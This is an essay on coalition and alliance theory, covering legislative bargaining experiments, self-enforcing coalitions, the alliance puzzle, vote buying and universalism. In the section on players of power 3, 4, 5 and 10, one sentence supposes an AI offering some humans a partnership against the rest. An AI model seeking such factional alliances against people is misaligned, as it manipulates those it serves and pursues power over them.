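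In the equilibria that Britz and Gersbach examined, a proposer secures endorsements from more than a bare majority (counting himself) only if d(n + 1) is at most 4, where n is the number of members and d is the share of the prize that survives a delay. Delay therefore has to destroy at least a third of the prize with five members, and more than 92% of it with 51. When delay destroys almost none of the prize, a proposer among 51 members gives seven colleagues about 0.054 of it each to endorse his proposal and another 18 about 0.020 each to vote for it. He keeps 0.27, and the 25 members outside this minimum winning coalition of 26 get nothing, even though the rule allows amendments. Agreement takes an average of about six extra rounds.

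Everyone can be worse off under the open rule than under the closed rule. With 51 members and d = 0.5, delays under the open rule reduce the expected value of the whole prize to a third. The first proposer can expect about 0.10, compared with 0.755 under the closed rule, and each other member can expect 0.0047, compared with 0.0049.

Legislatures use both kinds of rule, and their choice can change over time. Frechette and colleagues cite figures showing that the US House of Representatives restricted amendments on 15% of bills in 1977–78 and 66% in 1991–92.

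### Experiments on size and price

Frechette and colleagues tested both rules with groups of five students, who had $25 to divide and lost 20% of it after each failed round. Each student wrote down a proposal, and a die determined which one the group considered. Most sessions had 15 of these contests. The students got new identification numbers for each one, which made it hard to build a reputation.

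Under the closed rule, proposers learned to leave two members out. The researchers counted a proposal as doing this if it gave the two worst-off members a total of $2 or less. Only 11% of proposals did so in the first two elections, but 65% did in the last five, and most of the others in those five gave every member at least $4. Under the open rule, only 4% of proposals in the last five elections left out two members, while 44% left out one and 40% gave everyone at least $4. The students formed larger coalitions under the open rule, although the model predicted minimum winning coalitions under both rules.

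Proposers kept much less than the model predicted. In the last five elections, they took an average of $9 to $10 under the closed rule, compared with the predicted $17, and $6 to $7 under the open rule, compared with the predicted $13.

In the model, a vote costs $4 under the closed rule, but voters accepted only 69% of first-round offers between $4 and $4.99. They accepted 96% of offers of at least $5, an equal share of the $25, and rejected every offer below $4. What the other members received had little effect on how they voted. Voters therefore raised the price of a vote by holding out for what they considered a fair share, but this did not help the members left out of the coalition.

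Proposers could still have asked for more. Judging by how people voted, a proposal of $15 for the proposer and $5 for each of two partners would have earned the proposer an average of $13.38, but hardly anybody tried it. In a second experiment with 25 elections, a graduate student secretly followed a computer program that proposed increasingly large shares for the proposer. By the last three elections, proposers were asking for about $12. But when the student proposed the division that the model predicts, or something close to it, none of the intended partners voted for it.

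Under the open rule, including more people made sense given how little proposers asked for themselves. The researchers calculated that a proposer earned about $6.14 on average by including everyone and $6.12 by leaving out one member. Leaving out two would have earned the proposer only about $5.03, because half of such proposals would have drawn an amendment. The risk would have been worthwhile only with a larger share than proposers were willing to ask for.

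### Voters who compete for a place

Outside the laboratory, members usually talk before they vote. To test whether this makes a difference, Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, had groups of five students divide 250 tokens under the closed rule, again with a loss of 20% after each failed round. The model predicts that the proposer will keep 170 tokens and give two partners 40 each. In some sessions, members could send public or private messages after the proposer was drawn and before he made his proposal.

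Proposers who could not exchange messages with the others kept an average of 110 tokens in the last five rounds, compared with 144 for those who could. Proposers in a group that played 30 times without messages never kept as much as those with messages, so practice did not have the same effect.

| Experiment | Minimum winning proposals | Proposer's predicted share | Proposer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
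| Frechette and colleagues, closed rule | 65% | 68% | 36–40% |
| Frechette and colleagues, open rule | 4% | 52% | 24–28% |
| Agranov and Tergiman, no messages | 78% | 68% | 44% |
| Agranov and Tergiman, with messages | 90% | 68% | 58% |

The percentages from Agranov and Tergiman cover only proposals that passed at the first attempt, so they are not strictly comparable with those from the earlier experiment.

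The messages show that proposers did better because voters underbid one another for a place in the coalition, which reduced the price of a vote to nearly what the model predicts. Most conversations about price began with a voter naming the amount he would accept, usually in private. In one exchange, a voter asked for 50 tokens, the proposer suggested 40, and the voter agreed. By the end, fewer than 5% of participants in each round were using the messages to appeal for fairness.

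Some voters also wanted the coalition kept small. Baranski and Morton report that in a similar experiment by Andrzej Baranski and John Kagel, with groups of three, voters tried to get each other left out. A voter may have good reason to do this, because a proposer who pays fewer people has more to offer the rest.

Studies of two-person bargaining had found that talking leads to more equal divisions. Unlike a proposer who needs only some of the voters, a proposer with one possible partner cannot threaten to replace him. Agranov and Tergiman (2025) point out in *Communication in bargaining games with unanimity* that the same is true under unanimity in a larger group, since voters do not have to compete for a place when the proposer needs all of them.

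### Harder games and longer memories

The calculation behind the model becomes difficult when members differ. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which Alice, Bob and Carol take turns to propose a division of one dollar. A proposal passes with two votes, and delay does not reduce the payoffs. If all three proposals fail, each player gets a default payoff, for example 0.2 for Alice, 0.3 for Bob and 0.5 for Carol.

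Carol is the cheapest partner for Alice, although she looks like the most expensive. If the game reached the third round, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 0.2 and leave Bob with nothing. Bob would therefore buy Alice's vote for the same 0.2 in the second round and leave Carol with nothing. Since Carol would gain nothing by rejecting Alice's first-round proposal, Alice can win Carol's vote and keep the whole dollar.

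Agranov and colleagues ran games of one, two and three rounds with students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and the University of California, Irvine. They counted a proposal as minimum winning if exactly one of the other two players got at least 5% of the prize. At Caltech, 86% of proposals in one-round games were minimum winning, and the proposer's average share in them was 77%. In three-round games where one player was clearly the weak partner in theory, 77% of proposals were still minimum winning. But when proposers chose the weak partner, they kept only slightly more than half of the prize on average, and 62% of these proposals gave the proposer and the partner nearly equal shares.

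The students at Irvine found the harder games more confusing. In three-round games in which they knew the order of proposers in advance, only 54% of their minimum winning proposals included the weaker partner, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. When they chose the weaker partner, up to 90% of their proposals split the prize almost equally between the proposer and that partner.

Complexity therefore affected how partners divided the prize more than how many partners there were, at least at Caltech. Voters cared more about equality as the games became harder. Given how they voted, nearly equal offers to the weaker partner were close to the best a proposer could make, so the proposers were not simply making mistakes.

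Baranski and Morton compared the majority-rule experiments in which all members had equal bargaining power, and they also found that the model predicted the size of coalitions better than the division of the prize. Minimum winning proposals were the most common kind, and most groups agreed in the first round. But the discount factor, d, had no clear effect on how much proposers demanded. The model predicts that a proposer in a group of five will keep 0.8 of the prize if d is 0.5, but only 0.6 if delay doesn't reduce the prize's value.

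They also found that after a failed vote, members who had rejected their share retaliated against the proposer when they got the chance. There was weaker evidence that they retaliated against his supporters too. Baranski and Morton (2021) suggest in the published version that the prospect of retaliation may discourage proposers from demanding large shares. Retaliation conflicts with the assumption of stationarity, under which members ignore the past. In theory, members who remember the past could also sustain a coalition of everyone by punishing anyone who proposes a smaller one. Retaliation did not have that effect in these experiments, and most proposers continued to leave people out whenever they could do so safely.

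## Coalitions whose members can turn on one another

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, a partner who votes for a proposal gets the share he was promised. If nothing enforces the promise, the other members may take his share back once they have won. Someone who expects this will hesitate to join.

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) worked out which coalitions can last when members can expel one another. Each player has a fixed amount of power, such as guns or votes, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Any group with more than half of a coalition's power can permanently expel the rest. The members of the final coalition share a fixed prize in proportion to their power, and they cannot make a binding agreement to divide it differently.

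To rule, a coalition needs more than half of all the power. It must also be self-enforcing, which means that no group inside it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to expel the others. Whether a coalition is self-enforcing depends only on the smaller groups inside it, so we can check single players first, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on. A single player is self-enforcing because nobody is left to expel him. If several coalitions pass both tests, the one with the least total power rules, because any two winning coalitions have members in common, and those members get a larger share in the weaker one.

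### Powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10

Suppose P has power 3, Q has 4 and R has 5, so a majority is anything above 6. Any two of them can win. P and Q form the minimum winning coalition by power, with a total of 7. If they shared a prize of 60 in proportion to their power, P would get about 26 and Q about 34. If all three shared it the same way, P would get 15, Q 20 and R 25.

P should still refuse to help expel R. Once R is gone, Q has 4 of the remaining 7 units of power and can expel P too. For the same reason, P should not join R against Q, and Q should not join R against P. The weaker member of any pair would be expelled next, so no pair is self-enforcing. Since nobody has a majority alone either, all three stay together. Their coalition is oversized, because any two could win without the third, but each pair's weaker member needs the third player for protection.

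In McKelvey and Smith's proof, any subgroup could break up a coalition if it could get more on its own. Here a subgroup is a threat only if it would hold together afterwards, so a coalition larger than Riker's minimum winning coalition can survive.

Now add S, with power 10. The total is 22, so a majority requires more than 11. S could win with any one of the others, but it is stronger than any two of them combined, so it could expel whoever joined it once the rest had gone. P, Q and R have 12 units together, enough to expel S, and as shown above, they are safe with one another afterwards. They therefore unite against S, which gets nothing despite being the strongest player. Humans could distrust an AI for the same reason if it offered some of them a partnership against the rest.

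Being the strongest player is not always a disadvantage. If four players have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the players with 4 and 7 can together resist the one with 10. These three form a self-enforcing coalition and expel the player with 2. They hold 21 of the 23 units of power, although the players with 2 and 10 would have had enough to win with 12.

A strong player may even gain by disarming. Suppose S permanently destroys most of its weapons before the contest, cutting its power from 10 to 3.5. P, Q and S now have 10.5 of the 15.5 units, and none of them can overpower the other two. They have less total power than any other self-enforcing coalition that can win, so they rule and expel R. S now gets a third of the prize. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that players might give up their guns to assure potential partners that they will not be overpowered.

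The model is less convincing when players have equal power. If P, Q and R were exactly equal, neither member of a pair could expel the other, so any two could safely exclude the third, as Riker would expect. If one member of each pair were even slightly stronger, all three would have to stay together. The size of the coalition can therefore depend on a difference in power that the players may be unable to detect.

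### Which sizes hold together

Acemoglu and colleagues found that when players are almost equal, so that a larger group always has more power than a smaller one, only coalitions with 2ᵏ − 1 members (1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on) are self-enforcing.

A pair does not last, because the slightly stronger player expels the other. Three players are safe because no pair inside the group would last. In a group of four or five, three members form a majority that would be safe on its own, so they expel the rest. The same happens in a group of six, where the three strongest have slightly more than half of the power. A group of seven is safe because three members are too few to win and a group of four, five or six would break up, so nobody gains by starting an expulsion. The next safe size is 15, because seven members are just short of half.

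The ruling coalition can be much larger than a bare majority. Of 100 almost equal players, 63 would rule, 12 more than a majority requires. If there were 127 players, all of them would rule, but if there were 126, 63 of them could expel the other 63.

A coalition can therefore break up after a small change in its membership. If one member of a stable group of seven dies, three of the remaining six can expel the other three. If the group admits an eighth member, seven of the eight can expel the strongest. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, unless there are exact ties in power, adding or removing one member always makes a self-enforcing coalition unstable under majority rule. When two separate self-enforcing groups merge, the stronger one can expel the weaker one and still be safe. A single newcomer counts as a self-enforcing group of one, so admitting him makes the coalition unstable. Removing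 a member also makes it unstable, because if the remaining members were safe, they could have expelled him earlier.

This instability comes from changes in membership. Small changes in the members' power usually make no difference.

A higher quota does not necessarily protect more people either. Suppose that P, Q and R need 58% of the power to expel anyone. Q has only 57% of the power in a pair with P, so he can no longer expel P. Together they have just over 58% of the total power, enough to expel R. Raising the quota from a majority to 58% therefore reduces the coalition from three members to two.

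These results depend on the players' foresight. In the model, they reach the final coalition after at most one round of expulsions because everyone can work out what would happen next. If P fails to see that Q will turn on him, he may help to expel R. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc 2016) tested a simplified version of this kind of game in the laboratory. With experience, players became more strategic and behaved more as the model predicts. That gives the theory some support for experienced players, but a country or a faction may not get a second chance.

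Jandoc also found that self-enforcing coalitions may not exist if players become more powerful as they win more of the prize. The way members share the prize can also cause problems, because they may disagree about which coalition to form. If they share it in proportion to power, they all want weak partners, but under another rule members may prefer different coalitions.

### The alliance puzzle

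In these examples, power is fixed, using it takes no resources, and the stronger side always wins. In a war or an election campaign, the players usually have to decide how many resources to commit, and the stronger side may still lose. Forming an alliance can then leave its members worse off than fighting alone. This is known as the alliance puzzle, because rivals do form alliances, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany.

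Suppose A, B and C compete for a prize of 1. Each chooses how much effort to spend, and his probability of winning equals his share of the total effort. If one player spends x and the other two spend y between them, his expected payoff is x/(x + y) − x. He maximizes this by increasing x until a small further increase would raise his expected winnings by only the same amount, which happens when y/(x + y)² = 1. If all three spend the same amount, y = 2x, so x = 2/9. Each wins a third of the time and nets 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9 on average, or about 0.111.

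A and B now agree to fight C together. If they win, they must fight each other for the prize. In that fight, y = x, so each spends 1/4, wins half the time and nets 1/4 on average. A joint victory over C is therefore worth only 1/4 to each, while C would get the whole prize by winning.

Let s be the combined effort of A and B in the first fight, c the effort of C, and t the total. More effort by A raises the pair's probability of winning at a rate of c/t². Since A values winning at 1/4, he stops adding effort when c/(4t²) = 1. C stops when s/t² = 1. Together these conditions give c = 4s, so the pair wins one time in five. Then s = 0.04 and c = 0.16. If A and B each contribute 0.02, each nets 1/5 × 1/4 − 0.02 = 0.03, about a quarter of what he would get if all three fought alone. C nets 4/5 − 0.16 = 0.64, almost six times what he would get in that case.

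Two things make the alliance a bad deal. A and B expect to waste half of the prize fighting over it, and each would like the other to pay for defeating C. The same calculation with different agreements shows how much each problem costs:

| Arrangement | Chance that A or B wins the first fight | A and B each net | C nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fight alone | 2/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| A and B ally, then fight each other | 1/5 | 0.030 | 0.640 |
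| A and B ally and are bound to split equally | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| A and B also choose their effort jointly | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

An enforceable promise to split the prize equally only makes A and B as well off as they were before the alliance. They gain from the alliance only if they also agree on how much each will contribute, and even then C gains more than they do.

Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, found the same problem in a model where each additional unit of effort reduces a player's payoff by more than the last. Three equal players get 0.222 each if they fight alone, but if two ally, those two get only 0.151 each. The paper's formulas imply that the third player's payoff rises to about 0.41. Esteban and Sákovics also varied the players' relative strength and found no case in which both members of a pair would want to ally, though sometimes one would. They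 showed this only numerically and only for three players.

Similar goals reduce the disadvantage of an alliance but do not eliminate it. Two equally strong players who would each be fairly content for the other to win still do worse as allies than they would fighting separately. If their interests are identical, they do equally well either way.

The puzzle depends on players choosing their own effort. Esteban and Sákovics cite models by Stergios Skaperdas and by Guofu Tan and Ruqu Wang in which effort is fixed and allies are stronger together than their separate strengths added up. In those models, two of the three players always form an alliance. Fixed power also helps to explain why P, Q and R can unite so easily against S, since none of them can hold back and rely on the others' effort.

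### When fighting less helps everyone

The alliance of A and B reduces the players' total expected effort from 0.67 to 0.30, including effort spent in a possible fight between A and B. C gets all of the benefit because he is the only player outside the alliance. If everyone belonged to an alliance, they might all gain from the reduced effort.

Garfinkel (2002) showed that free riding can be enough to make alliances stable. In her model, the winning allies use what they have won for joint production and then compete over the output. Free riding makes the conflict between alliances less severe, and under conditions she considers reasonable, this benefit outweighs the cost of the later conflict between allies.

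Adding a fourth player, D, shows both why this might work and how it could fail. Suppose all four players are equal and the prize is still 1. If they fight alone, each nets 1/16, or about 0.063. If A and B fight C and D, and the winners then fight each other, each player values a joint victory at 1/4. Each player spends only 1/32 in the first fight and nets 1/2 × 1/4 − 1/32, or about 0.094, so everyone does better than by fighting alone.

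But C has a reason to leave D. If A and B stay together while C and D fight separately, A and B will spend nothing, because a joint victory is worth so little to them. C and D will then get 0.25 each. The two alliances can last only if C expects his departure to break up the other alliance too, which would return him to 0.063. So whether free riding helps stabilise alliances depends partly on what the remaining players do when someone leaves.

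### Allies in the laboratory

*Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) describes an experiment in which allies fought a common enemy and could then fight each other. Any solidarity between them disappeared after they won, and former allies fought each other harder than strangers did. Allies who expected to fight each other later also put less effort into the joint fight than allies who were going to share the prize equally.

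The evidence that they held back is less clear than the evidence that they fought each other harder. The working paper, *Brothers in Arms* (2010), reported that the prospect of a later fight did not discourage joint effort, but the published article reported that it did. The working paper also found much less free riding between allies than the theory predicts. People may therefore be better allies at first than A and B in the example, even if they turn on each other after winning.

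In a second experiment, reported in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), winning allies could choose whether to fight each other. The 282 participants at the University of Munich played 24 rounds, in which two allies competed against a third player for 450 tokens, worth 10 euros. Each player chose an effort of up to 250 tokens, and a wheel on the screen decided the winner according to each side's share of the effort. If the allies won, each voted to split the prize or fight for it. If their votes differed, there was a 90% chance that they would fight.

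In theory, two allies should always split the prize. If they divide 450 tokens equally, each gets 225, but if they fight and choose their effort optimally, each spends 112.5 and nets 112.5 on average. Participants who fought spent an average of 165 tokens each, leaving them with an average of 60.

Overspending is common in experiments of this kind, so the figure of 165 alone does not show that former allies are unusually hostile. The comparison with strangers in the earlier experiment is better evidence that they are.

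In some groups, allies who won together could split the prize only unequally, with 70% going to one, chosen at random after the victory, and 30% to the other. Even the disadvantaged ally would get 135 tokens by accepting the split, more than he could expect from a fight. But unequal shares made fighting more likely, and disadvantaged players started fights that reduced their own expected earnings. Allies anticipated this and put less effort into defeating the third player. One possible explanation is that people care about how much they have compared with their partner, as well as their total.

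Resentment over the earlier fight may also turn allies against each other. Allies were more likely to fight each other, and fought harder, when one had contributed much more than the other to defeating the common enemy.

In one version of the experiment, allies declared publicly before the first fight whether they intended to split the prize or fight over it. Most said they would split it, but fights were no less likely than in groups that made no declarations. Players faced no penalty for breaking their word, and the experimenters regularly changed the groups, so players had little reason to protect their reputation with a particular partner.

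### What could keep allies together

The Max Planck Society concluded in *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* that allies should agree on how to divide the prize before they fight for it. The experiments suggest that the agreement needs to be enforceable and that an equal division is more likely to last than an unequal one. Even an enforceable, equal division may not be enough if the allies still leave the work to each other, as in the example where an equal split brought A and B only back to 0.111.

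If A, B and C could make an enforceable agreement to divide the prize equally without fighting, each would get 0.333, three times as much as by fighting alone. *Sequential formation of alliances in survival contests* reports a similar result by Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran (2006), who found that a grand coalition forms if players can divide the prize and sign a binding contract not to fight over it later. When the prize cannot be divided, as with a throne or sole command of an army, the players cannot use this solution unless the winner can compensate the others another way.

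Repeated dealings can replace a contract if a betrayed partner can retaliate. Suppose two allies win a prize of 1 every year and share it equally. If one grabs a whole year's prize, the other will fight him for every later prize, leaving each with 1/4 a year. The ally who grabs the prize gains 1/2 in the first year and loses 1/4 in every later year. Sharing is the better choice if next year's payoffs are worth at least two-thirds as much to him as this year's.

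That calculation changes if he can get rid of his partner for good. He would then get 1 every year instead of 1/2, and the more he valued the future, the more he would gain. Ke and colleagues mention an experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas on repeated conflict between two players, in which defeating the other player removes the risk of future fights. In that situation, fighting becomes more likely as the future becomes more important. Repeated play therefore offers little protection in the model of P, Q and R, where expelled members cannot return to take revenge.

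Konrad and Kovenock (2009), in *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints*, showed that intermediate limits on each player's spending can also make alliances worthwhile, despite free riding and the risk of a later fight. A limit can stop an outsider from outspending the alliance and make the later fight between allies less wasteful. In the example with A, B and C, C spends four times as much as A and B together. If nobody could spend more than 0.05 in any one fight, A and B would win the first fight two times in three instead of one time in five. Each would net 0.25, compared with 0.283 if all three fought alone under the same limit. The limit nearly removes the disadvantage of an alliance here but does not reverse it, so Konrad and Kovenock's result probably also depends on other features of the contest.

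Making promises enforceable can also help a small group exclude everyone else. P, Q and R stay together only because P cannot trust Q. If P and Q could bind themselves permanently, they would act as a single player with power 7 and expel R. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when players can form binding parties, the minimum winning coalition by power takes control. They also show that a minimal winning coalition of three or more can sometimes break away from a stable grand coalition by redistributing power among its members so that they no longer threaten one another. A binding agreement therefore protects everyone only if it includes everyone, since players who can make one without the others can more safely take the spoils for themselves.

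## When a coalition gains by being larger than necessary

In the model of P, Q and R, members keep an unneeded partner because they would not be safe without him. They may also want extra partners because a larger coalition gains enough extra to cover what the newcomers take.

### What a newcomer adds and what he takes

A coalition's members should admit a newcomer if the expected gain he brings is at least as large as the share he takes. Under Riker's conditions, no newcomer brings that much once the coalition can win, but one may when victory is uncertain.

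Suppose a coalition of n equal members wins with probability p(n). If it wins, the members divide spoils of V equally, and each also enjoys a shared benefit of S. Each member's expected payoff is p(n) × (V/n + S). A newcomer lowers V/n, so the existing members gain only if the newcomer raises p(n) by more than enough to offset that loss.

For example, ten equal players compete for spoils of 60. Six of them would win with probability 0.60, eight with probability 0.78 and all ten with probability 0.90. Each member can then expect the following:

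| Members | Chance of winning | Payoff if S = 0 | Payoff if S = 2 | Payoff if S = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.60 | 6.00 | 7.20 | 9.00 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 5.85 | 7.41 | 9.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 5.40 | 7.20 | 9.90 |

If spoils are the only benefit, six is the best size by a small margin, because two more members would increase the coalition's size by a third but its chance of winning by only 30%. Going from six to eight lowers each member's expected spoils by 0.15 and raises the expected shared benefit by 0.18 × S, so eight is better than six if S is above about 0.83. Going from eight to ten lowers expected spoils by 0.45 and raises the expected shared benefit by 0.12 × S, so ten is better than eight if S is above 3.75.

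Now suppose six members are certain to win. Each gets 10 + S in a coalition of six, 7.5 + S in a coalition of eight and 6 + S in a coalition of ten. A coalition of six is best for its members however large S is, even if S stands for their survival. A shared danger therefore enlarges a coalition only if extra members improve its chances or share its burdens.

Members decide based on what they believe their chances are. Suppose S is 100 and six members wrongly think they are certain to win. They will turn the other four away to get 110 each instead of 106. Their real expected payoff is 66 each, compared with 95.4 if they had included all ten. Riker expected poor information to make coalitions larger, but overconfidence makes them smaller.

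The hardest part of applying the condition is working out what a member adds. In the example, the players left out do nothing. If they would instead join the other side, excluding them would hurt the coalition by more than the loss of their help, so the insiders should be willing to give them more.

The example also assumes equal shares. With spoils alone, the total expected payoff rises from 36 with six members to 54 with ten. If the four newcomers accepted 4 each instead of an equal 5.4, the first six would get 6.33 each instead of 6, and all ten would be better off than if the six had excluded the others. Whether players reach such a deal depends on how they bargain. In the bargaining game that Gomes analyses in *Coalitional bargaining games*, players choose a coalition only if it has the highest average gain. The coalition of six has an average of 6, against 5.4 for the coalition of ten,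 so players would not choose the larger coalition even though its total is higher.

### A rival who can buy members back

Extra members can also make a coalition harder to break. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) showed that a larger coalition may be cheaper to buy than a minimal winning one. Most earlier formal models of vote buying had predicted or assumed minimal winning coalitions.

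In their model, a lobby offers legislators money to vote for a change in policy. A second lobby, which prefers the status quo, sees these offers and then makes its own. Each legislator takes the better deal, and a lobby pays only for votes it receives. The first lobby therefore has to build a coalition that the second cannot afford to break.

Suppose 101 legislators don't care about the policy, and the rival is willing to spend W to defeat it. If the first lobby recruits a bare majority of 51, the rival needs to win over only one of them. It can spend all of W on that one, so the first lobby has to offer each of the 51 at least W, a total of 51W. With 52 members, the rival needs to win over two, so an offer of W/2 to each is enough, and the total falls to 26W even though the first lobby is paying one more legislator.

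| Coalition | Members the rival must win over | Offer to each member | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | W | 51W |
| 52 | 2 | W/2 | 26W |
| 60 | 10 | W/10 | 6W |
| 75 | 25 | W/25 | 3W |
| 101 | 51 | W/51 | about 2W |

The offers should be equal. If some members were cheaper to win over than others, the rival would target them, and the first lobby would have wasted money on the rest.

The lobby in this example is outside the coalition and only wants to spend as little as possible. Legislators dividing a prize among themselves would stop adding members sooner. If the prize is worth 6W and they share it equally, 60 is the smallest coalition that the rival can't break, and each member gets 0.1W. A coalition of 101 would be safer than necessary, and each member would get only about 0.06W. The rival gives them a reason to include nine more members than a bare majority, but the size principle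 still rules out adding more.

Legislators who dislike the policy are more expensive to recruit. Suppose overcoming each legislator's dislike takes W/2, half of what the rival is willing to spend. A bare majority then costs 76.5W, the whole legislature costs about 52.5W, and the cheapest coalition, which has 60 members, costs 36W. A bare majority would be cheapest only if overcoming each legislator's dislike took at least 25W. Groseclose and Snyder concluded that minimal winning coalitions should be rare.

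Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, showed that one of Groseclose and Snyder's supporting results, a necessary condition for a bare majority, was incorrect. In their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), Groseclose and Snyder accepted this but pointed out that the condition holds if the winning lobby leaves some members of its coalition unbribed because they already support the policy. The arithmetic for indifferent legislators does not depend on this condition.

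A more basic objection concerns the order of moves. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) quotes Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, who asked what would stop the second lobby from approaching legislators at the same time as the first. Groseclose and Snyder defended this order by arguing that a new bill has to beat the status quo, so defenders of the status quo can wait to see what they face. A coalition that has to last for several sessions also gives its opponents later opportunities to attack.

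Fehrler and Schneider tested both versions with 162 students in Zurich, who played the two lobbies. Each of seven computerised legislators voted for whichever lobby gave it more, and four votes were enough to win. The first lobby valued winning at 300 points. The experimenters varied how much the other lobby valued winning and how much the legislators disliked the change.

| Legislators' dislike | Rival's value of winning | Predicted number of offers | Actual, rival moves second | Actual, both move at once |
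|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 7 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 7 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 19.5 | 12 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 19.5 | 60 | 6 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

The predictions apply to the version in which the rival moves second. In most cases, students made more offers than a bare majority required, but fewer than seven when the theory predicted seven. The figure of 3.8 is misleading because about a third of the first lobbies gave up and offered nothing. The first lobbies that won in that setting had 6.2 votes on average.

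Large majorities still occurred when both lobbies moved at the same time, which weakens Grossman and Helpman's objection. But the theory explained only 10% of the variation in the number of offers in that case, compared with 42% when the rival moved second. A lobby that moves at the same time as its rival may make many small offers for a different reason, since it doesn't know which legislators the rival will approach.

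### Insurance against being left out

Legislators may prefer a coalition of everyone if they don't know who would be in a smaller one. Weingast (1979), in *A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms*, developed this argument to explain why studies of actual spending bills found unanimous or nearly unanimous coalitions when theorists expected minimum winning ones. The practice of giving every member something is called universalism.

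In Weingast's model, each of N legislators has a project worth b to his own district. The project costs c, which is less than b, and all districts share this cost equally. No other legislator will vote for one district's project on its own, so legislators combine their projects into a single bill. Under majority rule, the bill contains the projects of a bare majority. If every bare majority is equally likely, a legislator's chance of being in the majority is (N + 1)/2N.

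Suppose there are 101 legislators, and each project brings its district a benefit b of 10 at a cost c of 6, shared equally by all districts. A bare majority approves 51 projects that cost 306 in total, or about 3.03 per district. Each of the 51 districts with a project gains 6.97, and each of the other 50 loses 3.03. Before legislators know which group they will be in, each has an expected gain of about 2.02. If they agree to fund all 101 projects, each district gains 10 − 6 = 4 for certain.

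The average is higher under universalism because the legislature funds 50 more projects, each of which is worth more than it costs. Universalism also removes the risk of losing, but that doesn't explain the higher average, since the formula includes only expected payoffs. Suppose instead that ten players divide a fixed prize of 60. Under majority rule, each has a 60% chance of getting 10, and under universalism each gets 6 for certain. The expected payoff is the same, so universalism attracts only players who dislike risk. When projects cost more than they are worth, universalism makes the average worse. If b is 5 and c is 6, every district loses 1 under universalism, compared with an average loss of 0.5 under majority rule.

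Legislators might still propose such a project, because each district pays only a small part of its own project's cost. As the best projects run out, members stop funding new ones sooner under majority rule than under universalism, according to the class notes *Weingast, B. (1979), A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (2016).

A bigger problem is that insurance is attractive only before people know whether they will need it. Once 51 legislators have formed a majority, each can get 6.97 instead of 4 by leaving the others out. Dealing with one another repeatedly can keep legislators to the agreement, as it can keep allies to an equal split. If any breach would end universalism for good, a member who joins a bare majority gains 2.97 now and can expect to lose 1.98 in every later session. Joining does not benefit him if he values each session at least 60% as much as the one before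 it, which is plausible for legislators who expect to serve for many years.

A coalition of everyone doesn't have to treat everyone equally either. *Universalism and the Value of Political Power* (Koh, 2018) models legislators who negotiate as one group but know that ordinary bargaining will follow if they fail to agree. Those who would do well in that bargaining can demand more. Using a 1992 capital budget for bridges, Koh estimated that political power affected where about 17% of the money went.

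### Why the most valuable coalition may not form

Both the ten players with a total of 54 and Weingast's legislators do best collectively if everybody is included. One might expect them to include everybody, since the extra gain could be used to pay whoever would lose from a larger coalition. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements II*, traces this idea to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people free to negotiate will reach an efficient outcome, and that bargaining power affects only how they divide it.

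Theorists have since found bargaining procedures under which this fails, even when everyone is rational, fully informed and able to make binding agreements. Suppose three equal players can produce 72 together, any two can produce 60, and one alone can produce nothing. As in Okada's (1996) *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers*, each proposer is chosen at random. The game ends once a coalition has agreed, and delay reduces payoffs only slightly.

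A coalition of all three would give each player 24 on average. If players always form pairs, each can expect only 20, so a partner will accept about 20. The proposer gives one partner 20 and keeps 40. Including the third player would add only 12 to the total and require giving away another 20, so the proposer leaves him out. All three would gain by agreeing before the draw to share 72 equally, but after the draw the proposer does better by forming a pair.

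The grand coalition must be worth at least 90, the same amount per head as a pair, for three equal players always to form it. The same test works for any number of equal and very patient players. If everyone expects an equal share of the grand coalition's value, a proposer has to give each partner that much, so he will prefer any smaller coalition with a higher value per head. Coase's argument requires only that the grand coalition have a higher total value.

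Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993), in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, used a fixed order of proposers instead of a random draw and also found that inefficiently small coalitions can form. In some of their games this happens whoever proposes first, and in others it depends on the order. Players may also waste time before they agree. Kawamori (2006), in *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*, showed that the fixed order and the random draw are two extremes of one model, in which who proposes next depends on who rejected the last offer.

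Chatterjee and colleagues proved that sufficiently patient players have an efficient equilibrium if the game is strictly convex, meaning that a player adds more to a larger coalition than to any smaller one inside it. In the three-player example, the second player adds 60, so the third would have to add more than 60. Contests over spoils don't meet this condition, because the member who completes a majority adds the whole prize and anyone who joins later adds nothing.

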